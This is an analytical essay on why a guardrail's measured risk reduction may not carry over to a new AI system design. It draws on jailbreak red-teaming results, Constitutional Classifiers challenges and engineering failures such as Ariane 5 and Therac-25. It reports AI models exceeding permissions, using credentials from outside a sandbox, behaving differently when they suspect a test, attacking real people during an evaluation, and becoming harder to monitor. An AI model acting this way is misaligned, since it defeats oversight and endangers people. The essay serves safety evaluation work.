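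Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found an extreme case of a safeguard blocking attacks that would have failed anyway. They tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, using prompts from an automated search for successful attacks. One of the safeguards, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On Llama 2, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard. A simple filter for unusual text blocked only 295 of the 800 but changed the outcomes much more.

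Their results also help a developer decide which measurements can be reused. Three safeguards that looked only at the prompt had identical block rates on both models against each of three kinds of attack. The probe's block rate against one kind was 0% on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2, even though the researchers had trained a separate version for each model. Anyone who moves a probe to a new model therefore has to measure its block rate again.

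A filter that checks only the prompt can still receive different prompts on a new system. The filter for unusual text blocked 7 of the 800 attack prompts that the search produced against Vicuna, compared with 295 for Llama 2. The filter doesn't use the model under attack, so the difference must come from the prompts. A developer can reuse the filter's result for a given prompt, but not its overall block rate if attackers change their prompts to suit the new model.

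### When the test gives the defence too much information

The 99% share in Zhang and colleagues' study came from a choice about what to give the guardrail. Testing a guardrail against disguised attacks requires both the disguised prompt and the original request, because the judge uses the original to decide whether the reply is harmful. If the guardrail also receives the original, it no longer has to recognize the request in its disguised form.

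Measuring a guardrail on the original prompt instead of what the attacker sent makes a modest guardrail look nearly perfect. WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points (a relative reduction of 16% to 39%) when it read what the attacker had sent, and by 38 to 59 points (97% to 98%) when it read the original prompt. Applied to B's baseline of 70%, the realistic relative reductions give a residual risk of 43% to 59%, and the inflated ones give less than 2%. Adjusting for B's baseline or mix of attacks cannot correct this error, because it is in the measurement from A.

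The largest single drop was in a test of a different defence, ECSO, which runs only when a request includes an image. ECSO has the model check whether its first reply is harmful. If the model classifies it as harmful, ECSO has the model describe the image in words and write a new answer from the description. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attaching an irrelevant image to a disguised request switched ECSO on and lowered attack success from 68% to 5%. In that test, ECSO's later steps had access to the original request. When they had access only to the disguised version, attack success fell by 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

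The researchers ran those two tests on different days, and hosted models can change between runs. When they repeated both versions in a single campaign, the realistic benefit was 11 points, which could still be due to chance. All four combinations of model and attack that they repeated still showed inflation of 23 to 49 points, so the different dates explain only part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues expected the extra information to help ECSO mainly by improving its verdict on whether the reply was harmful. They tested this by giving the original request to one step at a time, and they were wrong. The verdict step made no significant difference. The benefit came from the step that writes the new answer, where the model was now answering the plain request instead of the disguised one. In effect, the test had replaced the attack with an easier one. (The result was clear only for the coding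 disguise, where the inflation was largest.)

Some defences do not have this problem. SemanticSmooth rewrites the incoming prompt in several ways and takes a majority vote on the replies. On InternVL3, it cut the coding attack's success rate from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version of the prompt its internal judge read, because it always generated the replies from the disguised prompt.

Researchers can easily make this error without noticing. The reference implementation fills every step of the defence from one prompt field, which cannot hold both the original and the disguised request, so a researcher who copies the code may copy the problem too. Zhang and colleagues examined four other sets of test code and a widely used benchmark. Some of these store attacks in a way that creates a similar hazard, but they found no other published figure that was inflated by it. It would therefore be unfair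 to assume that most published reductions have this fault. A developer who wants to project a published reduction onto a new architecture should still check exactly what text the defence received.

### Shares of refusals and harm prevented

Zhang and colleagues stress that the guardrail's share describes refusals, not the harm a system prevents. In their realistic text tests, WildGuard blocked 116 prompts across the four combinations of model and disguise, but the number of harmful replies fell by only 59. A share of 0% does not mean that a system is unsafe, because the model may refuse nearly everything by itself.

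The share also depends on whether the guardrail checks requests or replies. Suppose System A's guardrail checks requests before they reach the model and blocks 90 of every 100, including 36 of the 40 that would otherwise have caused harm. The model refuses another 6, so the guardrail's share is 90/96, or 94%. If the guardrail instead checks the model's replies and blocks 36 of the 40 harmful ones, the model refuses the other 60 requests and the guardrail's share is 36/96, or 38%. In both cases, the guardrail prevents the same 36 harmful outcomes and the residual risk is 4%.

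Removing a component and repeating the test gives a better measure of what it prevents, though the result depends on which other components remain. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence with several layers that leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks. Without its output filter, it leaked in 23 of 5,000, or about 0.5%, so the filter seems to add very little when the other layers are present. The filter also leaked nothing when the researchers tested it alone, which suggests that it could prevent the leaks without the other layers. If System B will have only some of A's layers, the developer needs a measurement of that combination.

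### What to report before projecting

Before applying a measured reduction to a new system, a developer should separately report the source system's baseline without the guardrail, the guardrail's blocks, and the model's own refusals. The last two show which component was refusing. The developer also needs to report the attack success rate with the guardrail on. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give this number, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful, and others refuse and then partly answer. In Zhang and colleagues' guardrail tests, the judges marked 5.2% of replies as both harmful and refusals.

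Anthropic has published component-by-component results for its classifiers, and other researchers have shown that partly separating the effects of components takes little effort. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) reports a result of 88.0% and states that it reflects the input and output safety checks together, so a developer who planned to reuse only the input check would know that the figure does not apply. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents in companies, reports that AI vendors' own filters stopped only 10 of 13,500 runs. Removing those runs did not change any model's safety ranking, so the filters did not distort the comparison between models.

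The unguarded baseline matters most when the developer replaces the model, because it can change drastically between versions. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If a developer added a new guardrail while switching to GPT-6 Astra and reported only the fall from 48%, the guardrail would get credit for an improvement that came from the new model. On that test the guardrail would have no harm left to prevent, so a 90% relative reduction would have no meaning.

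The developer should also name the attack and the model behind each number. With the strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guardrail model with 8 billion parameters, 3% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded under one search method and 19% under another, although the second tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. They conclude that a figure quoted without naming the safeguards, the attacker and the model does not transfer. If System B has a new model as well as a new guardrail, the developer cannot tell how the two will work together from even a complete breakdown of System A's results. The developer would need to test each model with and without each guardrail.

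## How a change of design changes the result

A developer who carries System A's 90% over to System B assumes that whatever produced the reduction on A will work equally well on B. This can fail in at least five ways:

- The safety component's surroundings change, so it meets conditions its designers did not plan for or loses a backup that used to cover its mistakes.
- The underlying model changes and produces a different amount or kind of harm.
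- Attackers adapt to the new design.
- The system recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- The developer published A's figure because it was unusually good.

B's true risk reduction differs from A's because B has new surroundings and a new model, and because attackers adapt. A's figure may already be misleading if the model recognized that it was being tested or if results were published selectively. Few people have followed a safety figure from one AI design to the next, so some of the best evidence comes from other fields.

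### The same software on a faster rocket

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

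The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the number became too large for the format.

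The software's specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. Both units ran the same software, so the backup unit shut down and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. A duplicate protects against random hardware faults, but not against an error that affects both copies. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

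Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the simulations of complete flights used a software simulation of the unit, partly because engineers considered the real one already qualified. The Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

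More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4's trajectory could not produce the value that caused the failure, whereas a normal Ariane 5 flight could. The engineers needed to know the range of speeds for which the software worked. The Board recommended that they state every restriction on the use of such equipment and check the assumptions hidden in the code. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be a list of the languages, prompt lengths and media types for which its developer has measured a miss rate.

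### The same software without its interlocks

A component can also lose a backup whose contribution to safety nobody had recognized. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses that a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine gave to patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had installed only eleven of these machines.

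Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, also had computers, but mainly for convenience. They kept the hardware interlocks of older machines, which physically stop the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state, whatever the software does. For the Therac-25, AECL reused software from both models but replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

One software error killed two patients in Tyler, Texas. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times as high as electron treatment does, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs much of it. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons, the software could leave the beam set for X-rays and the rest of the equipment set for electrons. The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second instead of the prescribed 180, while the machine's display showed an underdose.

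The Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the unusual ways they edited the treatment settings. Leveson and Turner describe the error as just a nuisance on the Therac-20, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Anyone who judged the software by the Therac-20's injury record would have credited it with safety that those circuits provided.

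AECL also issued an improvement figure much like a projection. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch system and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude, or a 99.999% reduction in the hazard. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the overdose, in which case AECL calculated the improvement for the wrong hazard.

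The machine in Yakima, Washington, burned a patient three months after AECL modified it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The figure misled the hospital about the risk and gave the staff a reason to dismiss evidence that the figure was wrong.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, partly on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. After the accidents, according to the article's sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company assigned every kind of software event the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour, and justified it by the software's past performance. AECL also added hardware protection, including a circuit that Leveson and Turner say halts the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

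The same thing could happen with an AI guardrail. Suppose a person approves risky actions on System A, and the guardrail and the person together cut the risk from 40% to 4%. The guardrail alone misses 16 of the 40 harmful attempts, or 40%, and the person catches 12 of those 16. If System B has the same guardrail but no human approval, 40% of its harmful attempts get through. From a baseline of 70%, that leaves a residual risk of 28%, four times the projected 7%.

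### A new underlying model

Developers often replace the model and keep the safety component. If each new model were a little safer than the last, the old residual risk would be a cautious estimate for the new system. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested whether safety improved with each generation across four generations of Google's Gemma models.

Mitra's program repeatedly modified and recombined attacks on each model, keeping the most successful one for each combination of strategy, text encoding and type of harm. It ran three times per model from different random starting points. An attack counted as successful if an AI judge classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also sent each model the 400 original requests unmodified.

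| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Evolved attacks, all types | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks, cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Evolved attacks, misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

A developer who used Gemma 2's overall rate to estimate Gemma 3's would have been too optimistic by about 15 percentage points. Using Gemma 3's rate to estimate Gemma 4's would have given an estimate that was about 21 points too pessimistic.

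With only three runs per model, even a perfect separation between two generations cannot reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Mitra does not claim significance. However, every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and results for the original requests rose and fell in the same way. The judge is a weaker point because a larger model agreed with only 74% of the harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked, so the rates for individual types of harm are uncertain.

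Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests that this change of architecture may have disrupted the safety training. Gemma 4 also processes images and was the safest of the four, so processing images does not by itself make a model unsafe. Changes in training data or methods could equally explain the rise. Someone planning a new architecture could not have predicted from this history whether the next model would be safer or less safe.

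A guardrail's effect depends as much on the types of harm a model produces as on the total. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful replies about cybercrime and 50% of those containing misinformation, and attackers try both equally often. At the rates in the table, it would cut the combined harm by 91% on Gemma 1, 83% on Gemma 2, 73% on Gemma 3 and 52% on Gemma 4.

Anthropic's models changed even more between versions. The company tested them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The rate was 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

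The newer models' lower violation rate is good news, but it makes an old monitor's record less useful. A monitor that stopped 90% of Mythos 5's violations would leave 3.9 per 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 commits only 3.1 per 100 without any monitor. If those are the subtle violations that the monitor used to miss, it could prevent none of them. They may well be easier to catch, but we can't tell from the 90% figure.

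### Attackers who adapt

Attacks that Mitra's program developed against one Gemma generation rarely worked on another. When Mitra replayed them on the other models, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful replies. A new model seems to share few of the old one's weaknesses, so an old set of attacks is a poor test of it.

Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, a 93% reduction. New attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, a 64% reduction from the 33.7% measured on Gemma 3. Reusing the old attacks measured how well Gemma 4 resists attackers who do not know that the model has changed.

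In the first version of the study, Mitra counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, including many harmless replies. This overstated the success of harmful attacks by a factor of 6 to 16 when they were replayed on other models, and by a factor of 2 to 3 on the model they were developed against. A developer who takes System A's figure from one study and System B's baseline from another therefore has to check that both studies defined success the same way.

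Safeguards outside the model face adaptive attackers too. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who adapted to each defence could defeat most of the published defences the study examined. An attacker who learns which kinds of attempt get through will stop making the others, so a guardrail's overall miss rate rises towards its miss rate for the category it catches least often.

### Systems that recognise tests

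Another possible explanation for Mythos 5.2's low violation rate is that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it would elsewhere. But a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The measured rate is an average:

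measured rate = share of cases with suspicion × rate when suspicious + share without suspicion × rate when not suspicious

Suppose the model was also suspicious in 96% of cases in Anthropic's sandbox test, although that figure comes from a different test. If it violated the rules equally often with and without suspicion, both rates would equal the 3.1% average. If it violated them only when it was not suspicious, all the violations would come from the other 4% of cases, and the rate there would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. There is no evidence that the true rate is close to 78%, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

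Comparing an old model with a new one is also misleading if they recognise tests at different rates. The new model could score better on an identical test just because it recognises the test more often. The developer would need to compare the two models in scenarios that neither identified as a test, which is difficult if only 4% of the new model's cases qualify.

Bad results are harder to dismiss than good ones on the grounds that the model recognised a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm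 real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

So good behaviour is weak evidence of safety when the system suspects it is being tested, but bad behaviour is still a strong warning. A developer who dismisses both as "only a test" will overestimate the new system's safety.

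Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Developers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If a monitor relies on the model's reasoning, its catch rate is therefore more likely to fall than rise when it is used on a newer model.

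### Figures published because they were good

A reduction can shrink when someone uses the same measure again, even if the design hasn't changed. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied trials run with the US company Opower, which mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave advice on saving energy. By February 2013, Opower had data from 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

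Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the electricity savings in the next 101. The conditions were favourable, because those ten covered 508,000 households around the country and included detailed data for adjusting the prediction to each new population. The prediction was still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for a programme whose widely quoted saving was about 2%. In a national programme, the error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

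The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that affected the result. Utilities in environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save, and added others later. For-profit utilities tended to join late and achieved smaller savings. A still earlier experiment on about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb had found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten Opower trials.

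This pattern can arise without dishonesty, since, as Allcott points out, it is rational to start with the most responsive customers. But adding more trials of the same kind does not remove the bias, and even 111 might not be enough for an unbiased national prediction. AI developers have similar reasons to start where a safeguard works best, such as with English text or a product whose harmful requests are easy to recognise. Nobody has a comparable set of guardrail trials, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

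Surgery for hardened neck arteries is another example. In the 1990s, two large trials tested it, but only at hospitals where surgeons had experience with the operation and few patients had died from it. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients.

Selection can also happen inside a company. Suppose a developer builds ten guardrails that all truly miss 20% of harmful outputs, and tests each one on 40 harmful outputs. Each guardrail has about an 8% chance of missing 4 or fewer, which would appear as a reduction of at least 90%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 55%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will see a reduction of at least 90% from a guardrail whose true reduction is 80%. With B's baseline of 70%,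 the true reduction leaves a residual risk of 14%, twice the 7% projected from a 90% reduction.

A reader can't detect this from the published test, because the test itself is sound. The developer has to disclose how many guardrails it tested, or retest the chosen one on new cases.

### A guard that worked on three models

Some safeguards carry over well. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) tested a guard that gets much of its protection from checking each reply before the user sees it. A filter first checks the request against a set of rules. If the request passes, the model answers, and a judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) checks the request and the reply and blocks the reply if it is harmful. Another model then writes a new rule so that the filter can stop similar requests before the model answers them.

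Slater sent 520 harmful requests to each of three small models from different companies. The guard's coverage is the share of requests that it stopped among those the model did not refuse by itself.

| Model | Refused by the model | Left for the guard | Harmful replies let through | Guard's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.8% | 443 | 3 | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.1% | 171 | 1 | 99.4% |
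| Phi-3-Mini | 83.7% | 85 | 0 | 100% |

Assuming the same coverage, a projection from Mistral would have predicted that the guard would miss about one harmful reply on Gemma and fewer than one on Phi. The actual results were close to this, even though the models' own refusal rates were very different. The smaller samples leave some room for error, since even with no failures in 85 requests, the true miss rate on Phi could be as high as about 3.5%.

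The guard's learned rules transferred less well than the guard as a whole. The guard started without rules on each model and learned a new set, so its high coverage does not show that one model's rules protect another. Slater tested this separately on the few harmful replies that had got through. Mistral's 223 rules would have stopped the one failure on Gemma. Phi's rules would have stopped one of Mistral's three failures, and Gemma's would have stopped none. These numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that Mistral's rules did best, because Mistral answered the largest number of harmful requests and so the guard had the most to learn from.

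Another experiment shows how much the judge contributed. The guard learned rules from 260 requests to a version of Mistral without safety training, then screened 260 new requests with its rules frozen. The rules blocked 178 (68.5%), and the judge caught 81 of the remaining 82. Slater concludes that attack success would stay low even without the rules, which mainly make the system faster and cheaper.

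The judge could work on all three models because it used only the request and the finished reply, both in plain text, and nothing from inside the model. Its results therefore probably wouldn't extend to harm that doesn't appear in the text, as with the images that bypassed text-only guardrails.

Slater tested only direct requests in a single message, not disguised requests, long conversations or instructions hidden in other material. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters. The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. In a preliminary check, the judge caught all 200 harmful examples and wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless ones, but the harmful replies were simulated. This is good evidence that the guard's coverage carries over between small models facing simple attacks, but much weaker evidence about a capable agent facing people who study the guard.

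### Features that make transfer more plausible

In the cases that went well, the safeguard checked the dangerous output itself, just before it could reach a person. The Therac-20's circuits monitored the beam, and Slater's judge read the finished reply. These safeguards didn't depend much on how the rest of the system had produced the output, so the Therac-20 could block the effects of a bug that nobody had discovered. The probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested reads the model's internal activity instead, and its block rate changed with the model.

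For an agent that can send money or delete files, checking each action before the agent carries it out is the equivalent of reading the finished reply. The developer has to confirm that every action in B goes through this check.

Transfer is also more plausible if the developer knows the range of conditions in which the component works and can show that B stays within it. Ariane's engineers could have made that comparison with the trajectory data they already had. An AI developer can compare prompt lengths, languages, tools and file types before running any attacks. The content of harmful replies is harder to compare, because nobody knows in advance which features a guardrail uses to detect them.

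The component should also fail for different reasons than the parts around it. Two copies of the same model, one acting and one monitoring, may miss the same problems, much as both of Ariane's units failed on the same number. The developer also has to check what happens after a failure. If a guardrail lets replies through whenever it runs out of time, this may hardly matter on A, where replies are short, but could matter much more on B if its replies are long.

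If a component has all these features, the developer has reason to expect a similar miss rate on B for similar attempts. The developer still can't assume that the 90% for the whole system will carry over, because that figure also depends on B's model and other safeguards. If A's figure came from the best of ten trials, or from a model that recognised the test, the developer needs a better measurement of A before projecting anything from it, however well the component is designed.

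## Constitutional Classifiers: one safeguard measured through successive designs

Since early 2025, Anthropic has redesigned the filters that guard its Claude models several times, and people have tried to break each new version. The results of these attempts show how well one version's performance would have predicted the next version's.

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. Each is an AI model that scores how harmful a text is, and the system blocks text that scores too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many requests and replies for each category,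 and the classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new kind of harm, the researchers change the list and train the classifiers again.

The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because an untrained person who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions.

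### A prototype that refused too much

The first design had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's request. The output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through, but it did not see the request.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which they conservatively report as over 3,000. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six.

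The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few users would accept that, so Anthropic needed a different version, but the 3,000 hours of attacks had tested the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues also projected from their test to real weapon-making. They modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful red-teamer had obtained six such answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation leaves out partial answers, which their model also allows for. They present the model only as an illustration. The independence assumption is its weak point, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak gets nearly all the answers at once.

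### What each classifier contributed

The researchers ran a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts against different parts of the system to separate the effects of its components. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it further to 0.5%. Safety training therefore cut attack success by about an eighth, and the two classifiers together cut the remaining rate by 96%.

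A success rate of 16% is surprisingly low for a model not trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so that even a full answer often lacked the harmful details. Someone attacking an unguarded model would have no reason to do this. The 14% is therefore a poor estimate of the baseline risk, and the classifiers may prevent more than 96% of the harm.

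The researchers then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new blocking thresholds. With a constitution covering the same weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. The old prompts also succeeded less often against it. However, Sharma and colleagues caution that "red teamers did not specifically target this system", so the results may not be representative. Mitra's replayed attacks on Gemma had the same limitation.

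For a harder test, the researchers trained the improved classifiers to block help with chemical weapons and ran automated attacks, including 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. A newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. (The earlier 14% was an attack success rate.) Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the attack success rates as 86% and 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95%.

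A developer who applied the prototype's relative reduction to this test would have come close to the measured result. The prototype's classifiers cut the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5%, and the same proportional cut would lower 86% to 3.1%. Subtracting the same 13.5 percentage points would have given 72.5%. The close match from the relative reduction is probably partly luck, because the guarded model, the classifiers, the questions and the definition of success had all changed.

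No single technique in the automated test got the model to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the improved classifiers would also protect against universal jailbreaks.

### The public challenge

Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited the public to jailbreak it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic says only that the system used its new technique, but the topic and timing suggest it was the improved version or something close to it.

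Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The prototype's main result, no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, did not hold for its successor, in which one was found within a week.

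This doesn't show that the new version was weaker. If both systems were equally hard to break, and a single universal jailbreak was equally likely to turn up in any of the roughly 8,420 hours people spent on the two, there would be a 44% chance of it turning up during the public challenge. The challenge also had fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not have this help, and that the company could have updated the classifiers during a real attack.

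The 4.4% from the automated test did not predict the universal jailbreak, because a filter can do well on average and still fail completely against one person. The 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attempts, whereas a universal jailbreak is the best result from everything that hundreds of people try.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the decision to look only for universal jailbreaks, since an attack that gets the model to answer just some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. This seems right to me, especially for a projection, because a test that almost never records a failure can't distinguish a good filter from a very good one. Anthropic's next study set a lower threshold for counting an attack as successful.

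### Four designs under attack

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs. All of them block help with the same four types of weapon.

The oldest design, which the researchers call the last generation, still had separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier did not see the request, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked harmless on its own.

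The researchers therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks it together with the reply as the model writes. This increased the filters' computation by about 50%. To compare the two designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the exchange classifier could not do better just by refusing more.

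The next design was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which decides what to block. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. The cascade used 28% as much compute as the previous-generation system.

The final design, which Anthropic considers ready for production, replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. On stored attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, which matters when a developer wants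 to multiply the effects of layers. The whole system uses 3.5% as much compute as the last-generation one.

Red-teamers attacked all four designs. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Each design's rate is the number of these vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries red-teamers sent. The last column of this table compares each rate with the last-generation system's and adds an exact 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts.

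| Design | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.47 (0.05 to 2.1) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.47 (0.13 to 1.4) |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.27 (0.006 to 1.8) |

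### How much 21 vulnerabilities can show

Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt with the exchange classifier than with the last-generation system. The published counts give 2.1, or a rate ratio of 0.47. The improvement is uncertain because the estimate rests on only two vulnerabilities in the new system.

Red-teamers found 15 vulnerabilities across these two systems. Two were in the exchange classifier, which received 24.5% of the queries. If the systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would be expected to have about 3.7 of the 15, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 25% of the time.

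The interval comes from the same reasoning. The exchange classifier's share of the vulnerabilities was 2 out of 15, or 13%, and the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 1.7% to 40.5%. A share can be converted into a rate ratio:

rate ratio = share ÷ (1 − share) × (queries to the old system ÷ queries to the new system)

With 695,000 and 226,000 queries, the interval becomes 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier might have done anything from cutting the rate of vulnerabilities by 95% to doubling it.

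The final design has the largest estimated reduction, 73%, but the interval runs from a reduction of more than 99% to an increase of 80%. If the final design were as easy to break as the last-generation system, red-teamers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time.

Combining the three newer designs, which all read the request and reply together, gives slightly stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, for a rate ratio of 0.43 with an interval from 0.15 to 1.1. Because the interval includes 1, this result alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. I still think reading the whole exchange probably made the filters harder to break, given this result and the researchers' good reason to expect it.

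All these intervals are probably too narrow, because their calculation assumes that each query is a separate chance to find a vulnerability. But a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and a skilled person who finds one vulnerability may soon find another.

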